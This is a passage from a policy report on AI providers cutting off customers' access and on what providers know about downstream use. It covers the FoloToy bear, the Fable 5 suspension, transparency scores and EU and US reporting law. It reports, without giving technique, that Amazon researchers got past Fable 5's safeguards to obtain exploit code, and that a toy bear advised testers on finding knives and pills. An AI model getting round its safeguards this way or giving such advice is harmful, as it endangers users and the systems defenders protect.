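Futurism reported that FoloToy told PIRG it had stopped selling all its toys during a safety audit. FoloToy resumed sales about a week later. AFP found that FoloToy now said on its website that the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. However, Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* found OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the models that customers could choose in FoloToy's web portal. Futurism asked OpenAI and FoloToy whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension,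 but neither answered. FoloToy could instead have reached GPT-5.1 through an intermediary. In its public statement, FoloToy described the pause and the audit but did not mention OpenAI.

The bear already worked with more than one company's models. When PIRG tested it with a model from the French company Mistral, the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. OpenAI could not have seen or stopped those answers.

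### Unofficial coding tools

In January 2026, tools such as OpenCode stopped working for many people who paid a flat monthly fee for Claude, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. These tools run Claude through a user's subscription instead of the API, which charges by the token. VentureBeat explained that OpenCode and similar tools posed as Anthropic's own coding software. Anthropic said the tools caused technical problems and told developers to use the API. It also lifted some account bans that the crackdown had triggered by mistake.

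With OpenAI's help, OpenCode quickly released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions. Some people evidently kept using Claude subscriptions with other tools, because Anthropic emailed customers that subscriptions would no longer cover outside tools from April 4, including the popular agent OpenClaw, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). Users could pay separately, but The Next Web (2026) reported that some faced costs up to 50 times higher. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic brought the tools back into its paid plans in May, with a separate monthly credit.

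Google seems to have taken similar action. In *Antigravity account disabled*, a thread on Google's developer forum about its coding tool Antigravity, a paying customer complained of bans without warning or a clear way to appeal. This is the customer's version of events, and Google may have had reasons that the customer left out.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

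Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

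Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Even a verified list of account holders would not have been enough, because Anthropic knew little about the end users behind each account, and one American company's account might serve employees and customers of 40 nationalities.

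Intermediaries had to carry out part of the shutdown. At 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the directive arrived, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* noted that AWS also updated its launch post. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day and apologised. Other Claude models kept working on all these services.

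The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. David Sacks, a White House adviser, disputed this account, according to Fortune (2026). He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. Anthropic and the administration were already in court over the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

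Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. The results support Anthropic's view that the bypass added little danger, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic had promised only to restore the cloud services as quickly as possible, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports a customer's test in which Fable 5 was working on Bedrock on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government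 standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

When the service returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A programmer who used Fable 5 for debugging in June might therefore get some answers from a weaker model in July.

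### How customers coped

Most customers could fall back on an older model. At Cosmic, which makes content-management software, some customers' workflows switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Cosmic offered the newer models again on July 1, but its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) warned that those workflows would stay on Opus 4.8 until someone changed them. Anthropic may have seen less traffic to Fable 5 afterwards simply because customers forgot to change the setting.

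Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) judged the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days, which left customers little time to become dependent on it. Gartner advised companies to choose their own fallback for each task, and to pause tasks that could not tolerate a model that was weaker or behaved differently. People might have to take back work that only the newest models could do well enough.

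Security teams objected most strongly. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, told the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They also argued that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was filling the gap, according to Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg that blunt restrictions could slow patching and divide teams that include foreign staff. The signatories wanted the models back, so their letter is weak evidence of how much damage the shutdown did. But some damage is plausible, because a company that loses its best tool for finding flaws will probably take longer to fix some of them.

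### What the cases have in common

| Case | How the provider learned of the use | Notice | Effect downstream | Restored or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Reports of a takeover by OpenAI | Less than a week | Free users lost direct access to some models; risk of shortages for others | Gemini and users' own keys; Claude Sonnet 4 for paying users by July 16 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Not explained | Not reported | OpenAI lost Claude for internal tools | Anthropic promised access for benchmarking and safety tests |
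| Companies with Chinese owners, September 2025 | Not explained; it knew that some used foreign subsidiaries | None | No customers named | No restoration reported |
| FoloToy, November 2025 | PIRG's tests | Not reported | Toy sales paused | Sales resumed with Coze or GPT-5.1; OpenAI did not confirm restoring access |
| Unofficial Claude tools, January–May 2026 | Apparently its own traffic | None evident in January; an email in April | Tools stopped working; some users' costs rose | ChatGPT plans, the paid API, then a separate credit |
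| Google accounts, early 2026 | Not explained | None, according to users | Users lost accounts | Not known |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A government order, after Amazon's report | Hours at most | Everyone lost both models | Older models; access restored July 1, earlier for some Mythos 5 users |

Providers can evidently cut off access quickly, even through intermediaries. The cases offer much less evidence that providers can find a business customer who breaks a rule about high-stakes use. Only the FoloToy case concerned how an integrator's product treated its end users, and outsiders discovered that problem. No provider in these cases said it had acted because nobody was reviewing a model's decisions.

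The table includes only cases that reached the news. Anthropic bans far more accounts, and a company that loses its account for breaking the rules has little reason to announce it. Some of the unreported bans may have involved careless medical or insurance tools. Reporters also favour famous companies and public quarrels, so the table is a poor guide to how much advance notice an ordinary customer gets.

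### When the threat works, and whom it hurts

A cut-off deters a customer only if losing the model would cost more than following the rule. Suppose having adjusters review every refusal would cost the insurer $300,000 a year, and moving the claims tool to another company's model would cost $50,000. Even if Anthropic were certain to find out and cut off the tool, the insurer could skip the reviews, pay for the move and still save $250,000 in the first year. If the chance of discovery were 1%, the expected cost of breaking the rule would be $500. The next provider might also cut off the tool, but it would first have to discover the breach.

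Publicity can make a suspension more damaging for the customer. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys, though PIRG's report might have forced it to do so even without the suspension.

The threat of losing access is strongest against customers who depend heavily on a model and cannot easily switch, such as DoorDash with its embedded model. Cutting off these customers can also do the most harm to other people. Sudden cut-offs for reasons unrelated to a customer's conduct, as with Windsurf and Fable 5, encourage companies to keep a second model ready, which protects their services in an outage but weakens the threat.

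Suppose the vendor whose tool sorts referral letters for hospitals handles 2,000 letters a day, 100 of them urgent. The tool files three urgent letters a day as routine, and nobody checks its work. An employee reports this to Anthropic, which revokes the vendor's key that afternoon. The nurses can sort only 1,200 letters a day by hand, so about 40 urgent letters a day go unsorted. If the hospitals need ten days to bring in more staff, the cut-off delays about 400 urgent letters. If Anthropic had instead given ten days' notice, the tool would have misfiled about 30 urgent letters before losing access.

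But if the tool were misfiling 60 urgent letters a day, ten days' notice would result in 600 misfiled letters, and Anthropic would do better to cut it off immediately. Anthropic would not know the error rate or how many letters the nurses could sort.

The choice is easier when the customer is a criminal writing phishing emails, because no patient depends on the output. Anthropic could cap traffic from the hospitals' vendor at its current level, making it harder for the vendor to add hospitals, and set a deadline for the vendor to show that nurses check the results. To set that deadline, Anthropic would have to ask the vendor how long the hospitals need, and the vendor would have a reason to exaggerate.

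## What providers disclose, and whether they gain by not knowing, 2023–2026

In most of the cut-off cases of 2025 and 2026, the provider either heard about the problem from outsiders or did not explain how it found out. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how much providers know about their customers. Providers may know more than they publish, or they may have reasons not to find out more.

### How the Transparency Index works

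The most systematic measure of what providers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. They give each company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it has published enough information. For one of these points, a company must say how many queries its model receives each month, to one significant figure.

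*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index, which has 34 indicators on the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 "downstream" indicators on how people use the model and how the company responds. Two researchers score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. After settling their disagreements, they send the company its scores, which it can dispute or improve by publishing more. In 2025 this step raised scores by almost ten points on average.

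The index's method has changed with each edition. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information on ten companies themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked 14 companies to write their own reports. The companies published new information on about 17 indicators each.

For 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the list of indicators. Nine stayed the same, 36 were based on older ones, and 55 were new. Seven of the 23 companies they contacted (30%) agreed to write reports, compared with 74% the year before. The researchers wrote reports on six others, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent that searched for public documents. They scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 or OpenAI's o3.

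*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), does not seem to have a 2026 edition yet. In July 2026, its website (CRFM, 2025) still presented the December 2025 results as the latest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) also published their paper in a journal, but it covers the same edition.

### What companies disclose about use and enforcement

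Twenty-four of the downstream indicators cover use, usage policies and monitoring:

- **Usage data (5):** the sales channels from which the company gets usage data, the amount of use, a dataset that sorts requests into categories, the policy on keeping and deleting data, and use by region.
- **Impact (7):** the company's own main products that use the model, the number of people who use them, the main outside products, the split between consumers and businesses, the five biggest business users, the five largest government contracts, and an assessment of benefits.
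- **Usage policy (5):** who may use the model, what for, how the company enforces its rules, how often it does so, and how the rules differ by region.
- **Monitoring after release (7):** rewards for finding flaws, a way to report them, legal protection for outside testers, reports of security incidents, reports of misuse, joint evaluations with governments, and user feedback.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Usage policy (of 5) | Monitoring (of 7) |
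|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Writer | 72 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
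| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Companies are much more open about their rules than about their customers. All 13 publish who may use their models and for what, so each earned at least two points for its usage policy. On average they earned 69% of the points for usage policy, but 29% for impact and 25% for usage data. OpenAI earned one point for usage data, for its policy on keeping and deleting data, and none for describing how people used its model. It has since begun publishing regular figures on ChatGPT.

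Anthropic was the only company with full marks for its usage policy. It reports 52,000 appeals against bans for the second half of 2025, of which it upheld about 1,700, or 3%. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the number of reports they make to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, while the three categories in Anthropic's *System Trust Reporting* add up to 14,825. These figures are good evidence that both companies search for such material, but they don't show whether either company searches for insurers that refuse claims without human review.

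### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and individual scores ranged from 14 to 95. Most of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Nine companies appear in both editions. Six of them lost 93 points between them, AI21 Labs lost fewer than ten, and IBM and Writer gained 47. The average change for the nine was therefore between

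(47 − 93 − 1) ÷ 9 ≈ −5 and (47 − 93 − 9) ÷ 9 ≈ −6.

The other 11 or 12 points came from companies joining and leaving the Index. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

Even the smaller fall among the nine is hard to interpret, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and because Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as those that did not. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

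A company can also fare worse because it documents a practice less fully. In 2024 OpenAI pointed the researchers to a passage on GPT-4 that described the company's reviewers, automated checks, warnings and bans. A year later, its document on o3 contained much less about enforcement, though OpenAI was still enforcing its rules.

### Publishing and knowing are different things

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores what the company publishes, which may be far less than it knows. Anthropic got no point for the amount of use because the researchers found no figure. But Anthropic bills customers by the token, so it must have a good idea of how much they use its models. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary.

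But since 2025 a company can also earn a point by saying that it lacks certain information and naming the party that has it. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got all five points for usage data. Yet Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed figures on the amount of use, and that both Writer and IBM said they lacked key information about how customers used their models. Writer presumably earned at least one of its points by admitting this.

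Rewarding that kind of honesty makes sense, but it means that even a company with a high score may be unable to find a critical workflow. The 100 indicators also don't cover how much customers depend on a model, so a company could score 100 without knowing which hospitals would be in trouble if its model failed.

### Why a provider might prefer not to look

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies say less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting risks could invite lawsuits. The same worry could discourage a provider from investigating its customers. For example, if a provider recorded that a vendor's tool was sorting hospital referral letters with nobody checking, a patient's lawyer might later use that record in a lawsuit.

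Monitoring how customers use models can also lose a provider sales. Since Google began requiring some customers to let it keep flagged prompts, OpenRouter has by default not sent the affected services any requests from enterprise customers that enforce zero data retention (ZDR). Google loses that traffic whether or not the customers have anything to hide.

A provider that finds a problem has to decide what to do about it. Suppose it asks 1,000 insurance vendors whether a person reviews every refusal, and 20 admit that nobody does. If each of the 20 pays the provider $200,000 a year, it can cut them off and lose $4 million a year, or leave them alone and have a record that it knew. In a courtroom or a newspaper, that record would look worse than never having asked. A provider is therefore better off not asking unless it intends to enforce its rule, which it can't do without asking.

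### Willful blindness in US law

US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out a test for this in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The defendant must personally believe that something is very probably true and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Knowing about a serious risk, or missing something one should have noticed, is not enough.

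An older dispute over music sharing shows how a company might try to avoid knowing what its users do. Napster kept a central index of the files its users shared. In 2001 an appeals court found that copyright owners were likely to win against it, partly because Napster could search that index and bar people who shared infringing files. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, offered software without a central index and had no control over how people used it.

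The Supreme Court ruled against the two companies in 2005 despite their new design, because there was other evidence of what they wanted people to do with the software. They had courted Napster's former users, and their advertising revenue rose as people used the software more. The Court also counted their failure to develop filters, but said this would not have been enough by itself.

### Cox v. Sony and knowledge alone

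In a later case, a service provider's knowledge counted against it until the Supreme Court reversed the ruling. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who appeared to be sharing music illegally. In that time, Cox cut off 32 customers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

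In 2024 an appeals court upheld the finding that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement, but ordered a new trial on damages. Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular customers and kept serving them because it wanted their money. A lawyer who read that decision could reasonably have advised a technology company to learn as little as possible about its customers, or at least to act on whatever it learned.

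The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the decision on March 25, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Writing for seven justices, Justice Thomas held that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public with knowledge" that some people will use it to infringe copyright. The company is liable only if it encourages infringement or offers a service tailored to it. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* applies this to AI and concludes that a developer is not liable just for knowing that users misuse its tool, as long as the tool has substantial lawful uses and the developer does not steer people towards infringement.

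For copyright, then, an AI provider now has less to fear from knowing about misuse and less reason to act on what it knows. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, complained that internet providers no longer face a realistic prospect of liability, even if they know about infringement and do nothing.

Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but under their reasoning companies would gain more by not knowing what their customers do. They thought a court could sometimes infer intent if a company was substantially certain that a particular customer would break the law. Cox did not know enough for that. Some of its customers were regional internet companies with thousands of users each, and Cox could not tell which of those users would infringe. A model provider that serves thousands of applications through a router is in much the same position. Under the two justices' approach,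 which is not the law, its limited knowledge of individual applications would help protect it.

Ochoa would have preferred that approach, and criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not know which buyers of its video recorders would misuse them, but a company that provides a continuing service can find out which customers misuse it and stop serving them. Similarly, Alibaba supplies a product when someone downloads Qwen, while Anthropic provides a service when someone calls Claude.

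*Cox* also covers only copyright. In trademark law, a supplier can be liable if it "has reason to know" that a customer is infringing, although Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge this standard. Websites that host users' files have no duty to search for infringing ones, but they can lose a legal defence if they learn of a specific file and do not remove it quickly. A patient harmed by a missorted referral letter would probably sue for negligence, where a court could consider what the provider should have known, so not looking would be a weaker defence.

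### Zero data retention under the test

Suppose the vendor of the claims tool has zero data retention (ZDR), and the tool denies claims without the human review that the provider's policy requires. Is the provider willfully blind?

It probably does not meet the first part of the test. A provider with thousands of customers must suspect that some of them skip the review, but it has no particular reason to suspect this vendor. Courts have drawn a similar line for websites that host files, requiring knowledge of specific infringing material rather than a general awareness that some users infringe.

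The second part is closer. ZDR is a deliberate choice, and it stops the provider from reviewing old requests. But the vendor asked for it, the provider offers it on published terms, and classifiers still check requests as they pass through. The deleted content would not have shown whether an adjuster read each file, so deleting it is a poor way to avoid learning that.

A court might well find both parts satisfied if one of the vendor's employees had also told the provider that nobody reviewed the refusals, and a manager had responded by moving the vendor to ZDR and telling investigators not to ask questions. A provider that never thought to ask is careless at most. It would be at greater legal risk if it already believed that many of the answers would be bad and removed the question from a form because its lawyers feared them.

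Even then, willful blindness only counts as knowledge. The person suing would still need a law that makes the provider liable for what it knew, and a customer's breach of a usage policy does not by itself break such a law.

Providers also have a good reply to the whole accusation, which is that customers ask for ZDR to protect confidential data. Privacy law also favors keeping less data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A provider that stored every insurance claim to look for missing reviews would have trouble defending the practice, especially since the claims would not show whether a review was missing.

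Privacy is a reason not to store claims, but a provider could still learn who reviews the refusals by asking the vendor, without reading any of them. Customers have good reasons to want storage turned off, and that can also be convenient for a provider that would rather not know how they use its model.

### What providers' behaviour suggests

OpenAI and Anthropic make API customers apply for zero data retention (ZDR). If they wanted to know as little as possible, they would probably make it the default. Both also search for child sexual abuse material, although US law only requires online services to report what they find, not to search for it.

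Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with ZDR. This is the best evidence that providers don't always prefer ignorance, because Anthropic chose to see more at the risk of losing some of the business customers who care most about privacy.

Providers also have commercial reasons to monitor how customers use their models. Unauthorised resellers and rivals that copy a model's abilities threaten revenue, and a scandal like the one over FoloToy's teddy bear embarrasses the company whose model it used. Business customers may also reward openness. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than double the average for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues think this is because a company that builds a model into its product takes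 on some of the model's risks and wants to know about them. But these customers want information about the model, and many would object if the provider wanted more information about them.

The evidence on the other side consists mostly of information and records that providers do not require from customers. OpenAI no longer makes developers register their applications, and Anthropic's form for Bedrock has no question about what would happen if Claude failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not require customers to keep records of human review.

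Fear of liability could explain these gaps, but so could the cost of processing the answers or a wish not to annoy customers. OpenAI gave other reasons for ending registration, and there is no public evidence that a provider chose not to ask a question because of what it might learn.

Providers look hardest for misuse that could cause a disaster, break the criminal law or cost them money. They make much less effort to find out about ordinary-looking work that could hurt someone if it went wrong. A provider could easily start to learn about this work by asking customers in medicine, insurance and other high-risk areas who reviews the model's outputs and what happens if the model is unavailable. If the provider's lawyers objected to receiving the answers, that would be better evidence of deliberate ignorance than any privacy setting.

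## Legal duties to report use back to the provider, 2024–2026

A provider can ask customers to say who reviews its model's outputs, but they don't have to answer unless a contract or a law requires it. The EU's AI Act is the law most likely to do so. It entered into force in August 2024 and places duties on nearly every company between a model's developer and the people affected by the model's outputs.

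The Act uses the word "provider" in two senses. Anthropic is a model provider because it develops a general-purpose model. The vendor of the claims tool is a system provider because it sells a finished AI system under its own name, even though it developed no model. The insurer, which uses the tool, is a deployer.

Many of the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Such systems include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure.

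### What model providers must tell integrators

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model provider to write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex 12 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can go into, the usage policy and the release date. Providers may hold back trade secrets. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk".

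A provider can presumably meet most of this duty by publishing a document on its website, and it doesn't have to find out who reads it. The document describes the types of system the model can be built into, and the provider can write it without knowing of any actual system that uses the model.

### What deployers and system providers must report

Suppose a health insurer uses a vendor's tool, built on Claude, to set premiums for individual customers. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists this use, so the tool is high-risk.

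Under Article 26, the insurer must monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions and pass relevant information to the vendor. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the tool. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the vendor. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance on these reports (2025), covers malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to harms including death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

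Financial institutions that follow the governance rules in EU financial law count as having met the monitoring duty. The exception doesn't mention serious incidents, so the health insurer would probably still have to report those to the vendor.

Article 72 requires the vendor to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the tool performs throughout its life. Under Article 73, the vendor must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor must then investigate and correct the fault.

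Suppose a new version of Claude misreads a common blood test, causing the tool to illegally overcharge 3,000 people with a disability. The insurer tells the vendor, and the vendor tells the authorities. Neither has to tell Anthropic, even if other vendors are using the same version for similar work.

### Where the chain breaks

Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement between the vendor and its suppliers that specifies the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Amendments in July 2026 added AI models to the supplies this requirement covers. But the information goes from the supplier to the vendor. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text on this point, describes the same direction.

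No article obliges the vendor to tell Anthropic that it uses Claude to price health insurance. Anthropic might still find out through the agreement, because a vendor that asks for Claude's error rate on blood tests reveals a good deal about how it uses the model. But Anthropic could also offer every customer the same standard terms and learn nothing about how they use it.

In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) doubts that direct agreements can work in long chains. A vendor may not know who supplies its supplier, and a model provider may not know that a high-risk system contains its model. Agents make this harder because they may not connect to an outside service until they are running. Schnurr proposes that each company deal with its direct supplier, which would pass requests further up the chain.

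That is more practical for the vendor, but Anthropic might then receive a technical question from a router that doesn't name the customer. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses. A supplier that knowingly accepted such a use would still have the duty. This exception is sensible, but it gives suppliers another reason not to know, much like the US rules on deliberate ignorance.

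Schnurr worries that uncertain or excessive duties could lead suppliers to stop serving high-risk customers, including those in medicine. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input, and Microsoft has an interest in how much a cloud company must share. The worry is still reasonable, because a provider that can't tell what a hospital might demand of it may find it easier to refuse hospitals as customers.

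### When an integrator takes over a provider's duties

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system it didn't build if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. An insurer that bought a general office assistant and began pricing health policies with it would take on a system provider's duties.

The assistant's original provider would then have to help the insurer. Since the July amendments, its duties have included handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The insurer would have to contact the provider for this help, but no rule requires the insurer to announce the change of purpose.

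According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), banning a use in the terms of service is not enough to protect the original provider if its marketing or examples promote that use. A general-purpose system can also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Read literally, this could cover ChatGPT or the Claude app, because OpenAI and Anthropic both allow credit and employment uses with human review. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the Commission is preparing others on Article 25.

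CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes Commission guidance from July 2025 on when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Cursor's Composer 2 would be far above it if a quarter of the total computing power went into the Kimi base, since Cursor's own training would then have used three times as much as the original. A vendor that trained Qwen on 5,000 old claims would be far below it. A company that crosses the threshold takes on documentation duties for the modification, but has no duty to tell the original developer.

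### The home insurer's claims tool

None of the high-risk duties would apply to the home insurer's claims tool. The EU insurance supervisor's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) identifies the high-risk insurance uses as risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, which leaves out both home insurance and claims handling. The law firm William Fry also concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines that a system used solely for claims management is not high-risk.

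OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules are broader than the Act's reporting duties. They require human review of consequential insurance decisions, including a refusal to repair someone's roof. So even if reports under the Act did reach model providers, they wouldn't help OpenAI and Anthropic enforce these rules against the home insurer.

### The Code of Practice

The Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that these providers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, separately from the reports that system providers make. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show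 compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter for the most capable models, agree to monitor their models after release. The chapter suggests methods such as collecting users' feedback, offering incident forms and anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. To find serious incidents, signatories also search news and police reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell downstream companies where to report them. The chapter says that cooperation with downstream companies "may involve entering into agreements to share information", but this does not bind those companies.

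A provider can probably comply even if a cloud marketplace doesn't let it see customers' content, because most of these methods don't require reading traffic. The provider could ask the marketplace for counts of suspected incidents, or add a reporting duty to its own commercial terms. Anthropic's terms already bind customers who use Claude on Bedrock, so Anthropic could add such a duty without changing who sees the content.

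The Code's reporting deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved. If a patient in Lyon died because a tool built on Claude filed an urgent referral letter as routine, Anthropic would have ten days to report the death after learning of Claude's role. That period might never start if the tool's vendor didn't tell Anthropic.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The companies can answer these questions only for incidents they have discovered. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

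### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one finished quality management standard for high-risk systems.

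| Duty | Who informs whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Model provider informs integrators | Applies since August 2025 |
| Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Model provider informs authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| Help for providers of high-risk systems (Article 25) | Suppliers and original providers inform the system provider | Starts December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
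| Risks and incidents in use (Article 26) | Deployer informs the system provider and authorities | Same dates |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | System provider collects data and informs authorities | Formally applies since August 2, 2026, but depends on the postponed rules |
| Where and how an integrator uses a model | Integrator informs the model provider | No such duty |

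The dates for Articles 25 and 26 come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Articles 72 and 73, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so these duties probably have little or no practical effect until December 2027. The amendments also require the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

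The duties on model providers are more enforceable because the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to models and order recalls since August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### The United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public, including a vendor's employees, can also report incidents. But SB 53 does not require integrators to report to the developer. The incidents it covers involve catastrophic harm and loss of control, so a series of bad insurance refusals would not count.

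New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it too does not require integrators to report to providers.

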